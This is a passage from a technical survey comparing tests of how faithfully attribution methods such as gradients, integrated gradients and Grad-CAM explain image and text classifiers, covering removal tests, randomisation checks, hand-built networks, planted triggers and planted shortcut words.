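The retrained model can also learn from where the missing pixels are, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. To measure this effect, Rong, Leemann and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, black-and-white images showing which pixels a map would remove (*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, 2022). With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for one trained on the full photographs.

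They describe the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class, which limits the retrained model's accuracy. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the last is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

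Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map removes exactly the object. The remaining pixels contain no information about the answer, and the mask contains one bit, because its position is the object's position. If the removal leaves a visible grey hole, the mask adds nothing to what the image already shows, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The retrained model can then be right every time, which gives the perfect map the worst possible score. If the filling is undetectable, the mask would add one bit to the image, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, as it should be.

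Random masks contain no information about the class, so leakage gives the random ranking an unfair advantage in ROAR. This may be another reason why gradients and integrated gradients did worse than the random ranking. Leakage can't explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, though, because it should raise the retrained model's accuracy, which was very low for both methods.

### ROAD

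Rong and colleagues therefore tried to make the removed pixels harder to detect. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

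ROAD skips retraining. To justify this, Rong and colleagues compared how eight attribution methods ranked under different versions of the test. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation:

| Versions compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, interpolated | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained or not, highest scores removed first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
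| Retrained or not, lowest scores removed first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Highest or lowest first, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Highest or lowest first, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

With interpolation, retraining hardly changed the rankings on either dataset. Skipping retraining cut the time for one method on CIFAR-10 from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

The evidence that ROAD gives consistent rankings is weaker. On CIFAR-10, interpolation made the two removal orders agree much better, but on Food-101 without retraining, the agreement disappeared. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves were so close that small differences could change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement may be undesirable, because a method can be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Grad-CAM's strong insertion and weak deletion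 scores on photographs are consistent with this.

Of the eight methods, only integrated gradients is among the four compared here. LATEC covered all four, and its ROAD ranking put Grad-CAM well ahead of the other three. Such rankings depend on how removed pixels are filled, as Poolpol and colleagues also found on one breast MRI transformer. Rong and colleagues compared four variants of integrated gradients in their own retraining experiments on CIFAR-10. When they filled the pixels with a fixed colour, the plain version came first and the SmoothGrad variant last. When they used interpolation, the SmoothGrad variant came first and the squared and VarGrad variants last. The large gains that Hooker and colleagues found for the squared and VarGrad variants may therefore depend on the dataset.

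*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD consistently give better scores to blurrier maps. Blurring a finished map doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model. Blurring might still improve the ranking of pixels if the original map was noisy, so a better score after blurring is not always an error. But Grad-CAM's good ROAD rank, like its ROAR results, is probably partly due to the smoothness of its maps.

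### F-Fidelity

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share. No attribution method chooses these parts, so the pattern of missing parts gives no hint about the class, and the same copy can be used to test every method.

The test then removes a random selection of the highest-scored parts, never more than the share used in fine-tuning. If an image has 1,000 pixels and the limit is 10%, the program can remove at most 100. To test the top 200 pixels, it might remove a random half, which is 100. For the top 500, half would be 250, so it removes only 100. The fine-tuned copy still differs from the original model, but probably much less than a network trained from scratch would.

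Zheng and colleagues evaluated the test rather than the attribution methods. They took one map and mixed in more and more random noise, which should make it steadily less faithful, and checked whether each test put the versions in the right order. The table shows the results for removing the highest-scored pixels first, where −1 is a perfect order and 1 is exactly backwards:

| Map and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Random selection only | F-Fidelity |
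|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 almost exactly backwards, giving noisier maps better scores. One possible reason is that the compact holes left by removing Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels revealed the class, while noisy holes did not. The balance between this bias and an opposing preference for smooth maps may vary with the data and the network. Whatever the reason, a ROAR score for Grad-CAM is hard to trust, whether high or low.

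When Zheng and colleagues removed the lowest-scored pixels first, all four tests produced the correct order. Removing a random selection without fine-tuning also produced the correct order in three of the four cases above. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, even plain removal worked almost perfectly with an LSTM, an older type of text model.

The procedure assumes that the original map is better than noise, because adding noise to a useless map does not make it worse. The main experiments compare only damaged versions of the same map, so F-Fidelity does not yet rank the four methods.

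### The randomisation test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends at all on what the model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

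| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, digit stays visible |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, digit stays visible |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that vanilla gradients and Grad-CAM pass. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM fail because their maps hardly changed when the weights did. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depends on how one compares the maps. On Inception v3, the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but that of their absolute values stayed high. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency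 maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on Inception and also found a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients after randomising only the last layer.

Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut. On SSIM, which measures how similar two images look, its Inception v3 maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods. This may be because smooth maps tend to score as similar on such measures.

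#### Why the image shows through

On a handwritten digit with a background of zeros, gradient times input gives every background pixel a score of zero, so the map looks like the digit even if the network's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues illustrated this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients, and concluded that the structure of the input dominates the product.

Gradient times input can produce maps with a rank correlation of 0.98 from unrelated gradients. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are ink with a value of 1, the rest are 0, and two sets of gradients are random and independent. In both maps of absolute scores, the background pixels tie for the lowest rank and the ink pixels fill the top fifth in a random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rank is 0.4 for the background and 0.9 for the ink. This difference is the same in both maps and contributes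 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.04 to the variance of the ranks. The random order within the ink adds only 0.2 × 0.2²/12 ≈ 0.0007, so the rank correlation is 0.04/0.0407 ≈ 0.98. With signed scores, positive and negative ink pixels fall on opposite sides of the background at random, and the correlation is zero.

The same thing happens with integrated gradients when the reference input is zero. Photographs have few exact zeros, so the effect should be weaker for them, but large input values still tend to get large scores.

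This resemblance does not make the scores wrong. If a background pixel is already zero, replacing it with zero changes nothing in any network, so its correct score for that comparison is zero. Faithful maps of the trained and random networks should therefore both leave the background blank. However, people may misread the map by taking a clear outline of the digit as evidence that the network has learned to recognise it.

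Some outlines appear without any multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues showed that the gradient of a one-layer convolutional network at each pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. This pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so even random filters can produce a map that resembles an edge detector's output.

#### Objections to the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) showed that the result depends on the images as well as the method. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, maps of a trained and an untrained network may both mark that object because there is little else to mark. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined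 the label and looked clearly different from those of an untrained network. Vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this test, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

Passing also proves little, since a method that ignores the model and returns fresh random scores each time would pass perfectly. When Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of random maps to calibrate their measures, the rank correlations were practically zero, as they should be for a good method after randomisation. Binder and colleagues made this objection in 2023 and argued against using the test to rank methods. They also pointed out that randomising from the top leaves activity in the lower layers intact, and that strongly active features are likely to keep influencing the output. Even a faithful map may therefore keep some resemblance to the original. Grad-CAM, for example, still combines the same feature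 maps when only the output layer is random.

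## Images in which the relevant pixels are known

Some researchers have designed the images, the network or both so that they know in advance which pixels are relevant and can check attribution maps against them directly.

Designing only the images is easier, but it doesn't establish which pixels the network uses. A network trained to tell squares from circles may use whole squares or just their corners. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the shapes near the edge. It was right half the time, no better than guessing, when shown only the central shapes. A test that counted both shapes as relevant would have penalised a faithful attribution map for leaving out the central one.

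### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues close the gap by setting the network's weights themselves. Their main network names the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, whose red, green and blue values are all 20. The network recognises a colour value N with a small detector built from ReLUs:

above(i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

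detector for N = ReLU(above(N − 1) − above(N))

For whole numbers, above(i) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. With N = 5, the detector returns 0 − 0 = 0 for x = 4, 1 − 0 = 1 for x = 5 and 1 − 1 = 0 for x = 6. To detect a full colour, the network adds the detectors for its red, green and blue values, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, which gives 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and softmax turns the four counts into probabilities.

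Under this design, the correct map assigns 1 to each pixel of the most common colour, 0 to the background, and −1 to each pixel of the other three colours, because those pixels lower the most common colour's probability. Zhang and colleagues also added channels that disturb the count whenever a pixel's colour is not one of these four or the background colour, to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images.

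They rescale each map so that its scores lie between −1 and 1. If aᵢ is the score of pixel i and gᵢ its correct value, then

precision = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|aᵢ|

recall = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|gᵢ|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the map's total that falls on relevant pixels. A method passes if its F1 is at least 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, but not vanilla gradients or gradient times input.

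#### The effect of the reference input

Integrated gradients failed with a black reference image and passed when the reference was the true background colour, although the two colours look almost the same to a person. Using the true colour mainly improved precision. With the black reference, the method gave random positive and negative scores to the background.

Small errors on the background add up because the background is large. Suppose an image has 1,000 coloured pixels with a score of 1 and 9,000 background pixels with a score of 0.3. The precision is 1,000/3,700 = 0.27 and the recall is 1, so F1 is 0.43 and the method fails.

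The correct reference makes the test easier to pass, because every background pixel then equals the reference and automatically gets a score of zero. Since all the other pixels are relevant, precision is 1 if we ignore signs, whatever the gradients are. A map that gave the background zero and every other pixel a random score between 0 and 1 would have a recall of about 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so it would pass too. The experiment shows clearly that a slightly wrong reference can ruin a map, but it is much weaker evidence of how good the map is with the right one.

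Zhang and colleagues also built a simpler network that counts the white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after division by 30. Black is the true reference for this network, and integrated gradients had the highest possible precision and recall for nearly all images. This follows from the formula, because all white pixels have the same value at every point on the path and the same influence on the count, so they must get equal scores. With 100 white pixels, the output is 10 and each pixel gets 0.1. In adapted versions of the insertion and deletion tests, integrated gradients scored 0.975 and 0.025, the best results possible. Grad-CAM scored 0.883 and 0.117, and a random ranking scored about 0.50 on both.

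Guided backpropagation, however, also marked black pixels inside the patches. Vanilla gradients would probably do the same, because turning a black pixel white changes the count as much as turning a white one black. Gradient times input would avoid this error, since it gives every black pixel a score of zero.

#### Grad-CAM's conditional pass

Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so Zhang and colleagues tested it only on positive evidence, the pixels of the winning colour. They also blurred the correct map to allow for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Grad-CAM passed under these conditions, with high recall, but enlarging its small grid to image size spread the scores onto irrelevant pixels and lowered precision. Yet it ranked last of eight methods by F1 on positive evidence in the paper's appendix, one place behind integrated gradients.

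#### Checking the removal tests

Because the correct map is known, Zhang and colleagues could also check whether removal tests rank methods correctly. They ranked eight methods by F1 and by each of three removal tests, then compared the rankings, once with unfamiliar colours disturbing the network and once without.

| Rank correlation with F1 | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
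| Published, with disturbance | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Published, without disturbance | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Recalculated, with disturbance | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Recalculated, without disturbance | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The lower two rows come from applying the usual formula to the ranks in the appendix, and they do not match the published correlations. Both sets of correlations show that all three tests are less reliable when unfamiliar inputs disturb the network, as critics of removal tests had suspected. The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only eight methods, and because the F1 ranks come from positive evidence in one condition and from all evidence in the other.

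#### Built and trained networks

Hand-built networks may behave quite differently from trained ones. Zhang and colleagues accept this and treat their test as a sanity check. They argue that attribution methods are usually claimed to work for a whole class of networks, so failing on one network in the class is enough to refute the claim, though passing doesn't prove it. They also built their networks from conventional components and at a realistic size. One has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, compared with 10 layers and about 1.2 million parameters in ResNet-8, a small trained network.

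The logic is sound, but the standard is very strict. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, so a failure matters if its cause also occurs in trained networks. The reference input is one such cause. Zhang and colleagues found that integrated gradients, applied to the trained classifier VGG16, highlighted different objects in photographs depending on the reference.

The colour detectors are harder to defend as a model of ordinary networks. As a pixel moves in a straight line from the background colour to (255, 127, 0), its three values change by 235, 107 and 20. Because these changes add up to 362, the detector for that colour responds only over the last 1/362 of the path. Its output forms a narrow spike at the exact colour, where the slope is undefined. Methods based on slopes could do badly on such a function and still do well on the smoother functions that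 training tends to produce.

### Does Grad-CAM's advantage come from its formula or its layer?

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to a late layer and the other three methods to the pixels, so most comparisons mix the effect of the method with the effect of the layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) separates the two by applying every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer. It uses seven trained convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152.

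Their test images are 2 × 2 grids of ImageNet photographs, each of which the network classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99 on its own. In the ordinary version of the test, the four photographs show different classes. The score is the share of a map's positive total that falls in the cell of the class being explained. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one 0.25. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method, with these results for VGG19:

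| Method | Input | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | close to chance | poor | very good |
| Integrated gradients | close to chance | poor | very good |
| Grad-CAM | below 0.25 | poor | very good |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | good | good | good |

The three unsmoothed methods performed about equally well at the final layer. At the input, Grad-CAM highlighted edges in all four photographs, whatever the class. The other networks showed the same trends. Grad-CAM's usual advantage in locating objects therefore comes from the layer where people apply it.

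For five of the seven networks, the agreement at the final layer follows from algebra alone. Like ResNet-50, these networks end in averaging and one linear layer, so every position has the same derivative and gradient times input equals Grad-CAM before the cut-off at zero. Integrated gradients with a zero reference also give the same result. Only the two VGG networks, which end in several fully connected layers, provide independent evidence.

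The difference in layer also explains why Grad-CAM had a much better insertion score than integrated gradients when Kowsar and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on photographs. If they had applied both methods at the last layer, the maps would have been practically identical.

Vanilla gradients are the exception. When every position has the same derivative, the gradient map at the final layer is uniform and scores exactly 0.25. The gradient measures how strongly the network would respond to a pattern at each position, so finding where the pattern is requires the feature map.

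#### Regions that cannot affect the output

A high share in the right cell does not prove that a map is faithful, because the network sees the whole grid. If two of the photographs show similar breeds of dog, fur in one cell may raise the score of the other breed. Rao and colleagues built a stricter test called DiFull, in which each cell has its own classification head (the final layers that turn feature maps into class scores). The network processes the cells separately, so the three other photographs cannot affect the output, and any attribution they receive is an error. To make the test harder, the top left and bottom right cells show the same class.

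Vanilla gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients were almost perfect at every layer. This was almost guaranteed, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM at the final layer did worse than on the ordinary grid, because it marked both photographs of the repeated class.

Grad-CAM's averaging step is the cause. Suppose a single feature map has one position per cell, with values 3, 0, 0 and 3. The head for the top left cell multiplies that cell's value by 2.

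| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Derivative | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The average derivative is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives half of its total attribution to a cell with no influence. Layer-CAM, a related method that skips the averaging, did not have this error, so the fault lies in Grad-CAM's formula.

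Ordinary networks do not have disconnected heads, so Rao and colleagues also tested a milder version, DiPart, in which each head can use nearby parts of the neighbouring cells, as in a normal convolutional network. The results were very similar. A network that averages its final feature maps over the whole image still cannot produce this error, so the problem concerns networks that treat positions differently, such as the models Rao and colleagues mention that learn to rely on one fixed region of the image.

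DiFull also doesn't check whether the scores inside the correct cell are right, so a map that put all its attribution on one irrelevant pixel there would get a perfect score. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good result necessary but not sufficient.

#### Smoothing integrated gradients

The last row of the first table in this comparison comes from blurring finished integrated gradients maps, which needs no further runs of the network. On VGG19, with grids of 448 × 448 pixels, the pixel-level map blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide localised better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. The blurred maps also did well on DiFull, with a slight loss because blurring spreads some of the scores across cell borders.

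Blurring helps because positive and negative attributions cancel out. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in the dog's cell have attributions of 3, −2, 3 and −2, and four in the wolf's cell have 2, −3, 2 and −3. The dog's cell holds 6 of the 10 positive points, or 60%. Averaging each group gives 0.5 for the dog and −0.5 for the wolf, so the dog's cell now holds all of the positive total. The noisy map already contained the right information, but the metric ignored its negative values.

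Rao and colleagues also checked whether the smoothed maps and Grad-CAM at the final layer succeeded on the same images. They report the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores:

| Width of the blur in pixels | None | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
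| Gradient times input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), the first version of the work, reports that the correlation for integrated gradients rose from 0.34 to 0.80 on the smaller VGG11. These figures concern success on the same images, so they do not show that the maps agree pixel by pixel.

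Smoothing barely improved gradient times input on ResNet-152. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step that centres the values inside a network around zero and that VGG19 lacks. After centring, the sign of a value times its weight is a poor indicator of whether the value supports the class, and that information moves into the bias terms. When they repeated the test on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, smoothing again brought no systematic gain. Smoothing did improve integrated gradients on both kinds of network, perhaps because completeness makes their scores account for the effect of the biases.

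These experiments partly settle whether Grad-CAM performs well because its maps are smooth. A smoothed pixel-level map can locate the right cell as well as Grad-CAM does. Rao and colleagues did not measure insertion or deletion, so we still do not know whether smoothed maps would also match Grad-CAM on those metrics.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Researchers can also get partial answers from trained networks by controlling what the networks learn. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object onto ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pairing. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

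| Accuracy | Object and scene | Object on grey | Scene alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object network | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene network | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The object is essential to the object network and slightly harmful to the other, so a good map should give it much higher scores in the object network. Among the methods that score pixels, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks, while vanilla gradients showed only a small one.

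Yang and Kim also varied an object's importance in finer steps. When a dog appeared in every training image of bamboo forests but in no other scene, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had a dog, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this trend closely, while those of the other pixel-scoring methods changed much less.

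Another test uses only the scene network. A pasted object matters less to its output than the scenery it hides, so that area should get a lower score when the object is present. This happened most often with Grad-CAM and vanilla gradients. Scores for random areas would be lower about half the time.

In the last test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of an added dog until adding it left the network's output almost unchanged. In one example, the output moved by 0.2, compared with a total size of 31.9. The average score of the dog's area should then stay about the same, and they allowed a change of up to 10%. For most methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, the score rose by much more in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and vanilla gradients did better.

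Yang and Kim conclude that these two methods are the least likely to highlight something unimportant, and they question the practice of multiplying gradients by the input. However, they kept only the positive scores, which may exaggerate the problem. If adding the dog leaves the output unchanged, completeness requires the integrated gradients scores to have the same total as before. The dog's pixels could get scores of 3 and −3, which cancel out, but a measure that drops negative scores would count only the 3. Dropping negative scores affects gradient times input in the same way, but it doesn't affect Grad-CAM, which has none.

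Like Zhang and colleagues, Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. They do not claim that success on these images guarantees success on ordinary photographs.

### A digit and an irrelevant block

Vanilla gradients did much worse in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021). Each of the paper's BlockMNIST images consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other shows the same square pattern in every image.

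A ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks were evidently relying on the digit, but vanilla gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit. When Shah and colleagues trained the networks on images with the digit always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

They call this effect feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. For example, suppose an input has ten values. One of the first five is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. The function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every such input correctly. Its derivative with respect to each of the first five values is 1, so the gradient cannot show which of them contained the evidence.

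Shah and colleagues prove that something similar can happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer. For data of this kind with a little noise, at least one classifier with the largest possible safety margin has a gradient that is equally large in every block that could hold the evidence and zero in the blocks that never do. A network with 10,000 hidden units that they trained on the ten-value data also behaved this way.

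Whether this makes the gradient unfaithful depends on what the map is meant to show. The network checks both blocks for a digit, so the gradient correctly shows that small changes in either could affect the output, but it misidentifies which pixels led to the present answer. Gradient times input solves the ten-value example, because it gives the actual evidence a score of 1 and the other values 0. Multiplying by the input would not remove the square pattern in BlockMNIST from the map, because that pattern is not blank.

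Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, made the gradients highlight the digit and largely ignore the pattern. The faithfulness of vanilla gradients may therefore depend as much on how a network was trained as on its architecture.

### Planted triggers

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, called a trigger, appears. They plant the backdoor by adding the trigger to some of the training images and giving those images the wrong label. After training, the trigger controls the prediction, so a faithful map of an image containing the trigger should mark it.

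The test then replaces the highest-scored pixels with those of the original photograph. If the trigger is a small patch, replacing pixels outside it leaves the image unchanged, so the prediction can change only if the highest-scored pixels include part of the trigger. Using the original pixels also avoids the black and grey patches that ordinary deletion tests introduce. Unlike ROAR, the test does not train another network after computing the maps, so it evaluates them on the network they describe.

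Yang and colleagues propose four requirements for a benchmark: it should leave the explained network unchanged, use familiar inputs, have a verifiable right answer and respond to small differences between attribution maps. In their own judgement, their benchmark scores 3.5 points out of 4 and the alternatives score between 2 and 3. They criticise DiFull because its labels provide only part of the correct answer, as Rao and colleagues also acknowledge.

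Planted triggers avoid the objection that hand-built networks are unrealistic, because training still sets the weights. But they leave it uncertain which pixels the network uses, and Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand to avoid that uncertainty. A network may learn to respond to just one corner of the trigger, in which case a map that marks only that corner would be more accurate than one that marks the whole pattern.

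## Text classifiers with planted shortcut words

Researchers can plant a feature in text, as they plant triggers in images, by adding an artificial word that decides the label. But comparing attribution methods on text takes one extra step, because gradient methods do not directly give one score per word.

### From a vector to one score

A word enters the model as a vector. In the standard version of BERT, a transformer from 2018, this vector and its gradient each have 768 numbers. Researchers have to reduce the gradient to a single score for the word.

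For vanilla gradients, a common choice is the gradient's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. For gradient times input, it is the dot product, which multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the results. Integrated gradients use the same kind of sum, but with average derivatives and the difference between the token's vector and the reference input.

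These choices can rank words differently, as an example with two-number vectors shows:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient | (3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Length of the gradient | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Dot product of vector and gradient | 0 | 3 |
| Signed mean of the gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Length of the list of products | 8.5 | 2.2 |

The length of the gradient ranks A first, and the dot product ranks B first. The dot product estimates how much the logit would drop if the word's vector shrank to zero. The estimate is zero for A because its two products, 6 and −6, cancel out. But moving A's vector from (2, 2) to (3, 1) would raise the logit by about 6. The length, which has no sign, reflects this sensitivity because it measures the fastest change in any direction.

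The last two rows are other options from the literature. The signed mean is hard to justify because it measures the change when all the numbers in a vector rise together, and that direction has no particular meaning.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a disagreement in BERT. In one film-review sentence, the token "eastwood" got the highest score from the length of the gradient, the lowest from gradient times input and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model relied on people's names could not have told from these maps whether they were right.

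### Planting the words and checking that the model uses them

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets with two labels each. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences with an average of 20 tokens, and IMDB has whole reviews about ten times as long. The third is a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. For each dataset, they created extra training examples in three steps:

1. Copy a random text from the dataset.
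2. Choose a label at random and insert the artificial words that stand for it at random positions.
3. Give the copy that label, whatever the text is about.

The copies made each dataset 20% larger. The artificial words did not occur in the original data, and they followed one of three rules:

- **Single word:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Word in context:** "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if a third artificial word is also present.
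- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

For the second and third rules, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the words into some of the original texts without changing the label. This taught the models that one word alone is not enough to determine the label.

They trained two kinds of network on the data. The LSTM, which read each text token by token in both directions, had 5.4 million parameters, and BERT had 109 million. To confirm that the networks used the planted words, they built test sets in which every text contained a shortcut. Networks trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time on every set. Networks trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Accuracy on the unaltered test data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

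This check is convincing for single words but less so for words in context. Every text in that test set contains the third word, so a network that ignored it and used only "#0" or "#1" would also score 100%. The original texts with a lone planted word should have discouraged this, but we can't tell from the published accuracies how well that worked. If an LSTM did ignore the third word, a faithful map would leave it out and lose half its score.

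### How often each method found the planted words

The main measure is precision, the share of planted words among the top-scored tokens. Only the top token counts for the single-word rule, and the top two count for the other rules. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets. In the last row, the reference input is the unknown-word token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT.

| Precision | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: pair |
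|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients, length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Vanilla gradients, signed mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, special token | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

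On BERT, ranking words by the length of the gradient found nearly all the planted words, with a precision of at least 0.87 on every dataset. On the LSTM, gradient times input and integrated gradients were clearly better than gradient length. A random ranking had a precision of at most 0.10, so even the weak methods were far above chance.

A second measure, mean rank, is the number of tokens one must read from the top of the ranking to find every planted word. For ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, the best possible value is 2. With BERT, the mean rank was 2 for the length of the gradient, 82 for integrated gradients with the mask token, and 189 for gradient times input. With the LSTM, the length of the gradient had its lowest precision, 0.37, on single words in the Wikipedia comments, but its mean rank there was 2, so the planted word was usually close to the top.

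A method that finds single-word shortcuts can do worse when the shortcut follows a harder rule. On the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-word shortcuts, but its precision for words in context was 0.76 on SST-2 and 0.35 on IMDB. Bastings and colleagues therefore warn against judging a method by the single-word test alone.

They suggest that the length of the gradient works better on BERT because its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. The BERT result is notable because a planted word could appear almost anywhere in a text, and when Shah and colleagues varied the position of the evidence in images, vanilla gradients also marked places where it was absent. BERT's gradients were evidently much larger for the planted words than for other tokens.

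#### Settings for integrated gradients

On BERT, the precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the reference input. For single-word shortcuts in IMDB reviews, precision was 0.99 with the mask token, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token that fills up short texts. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

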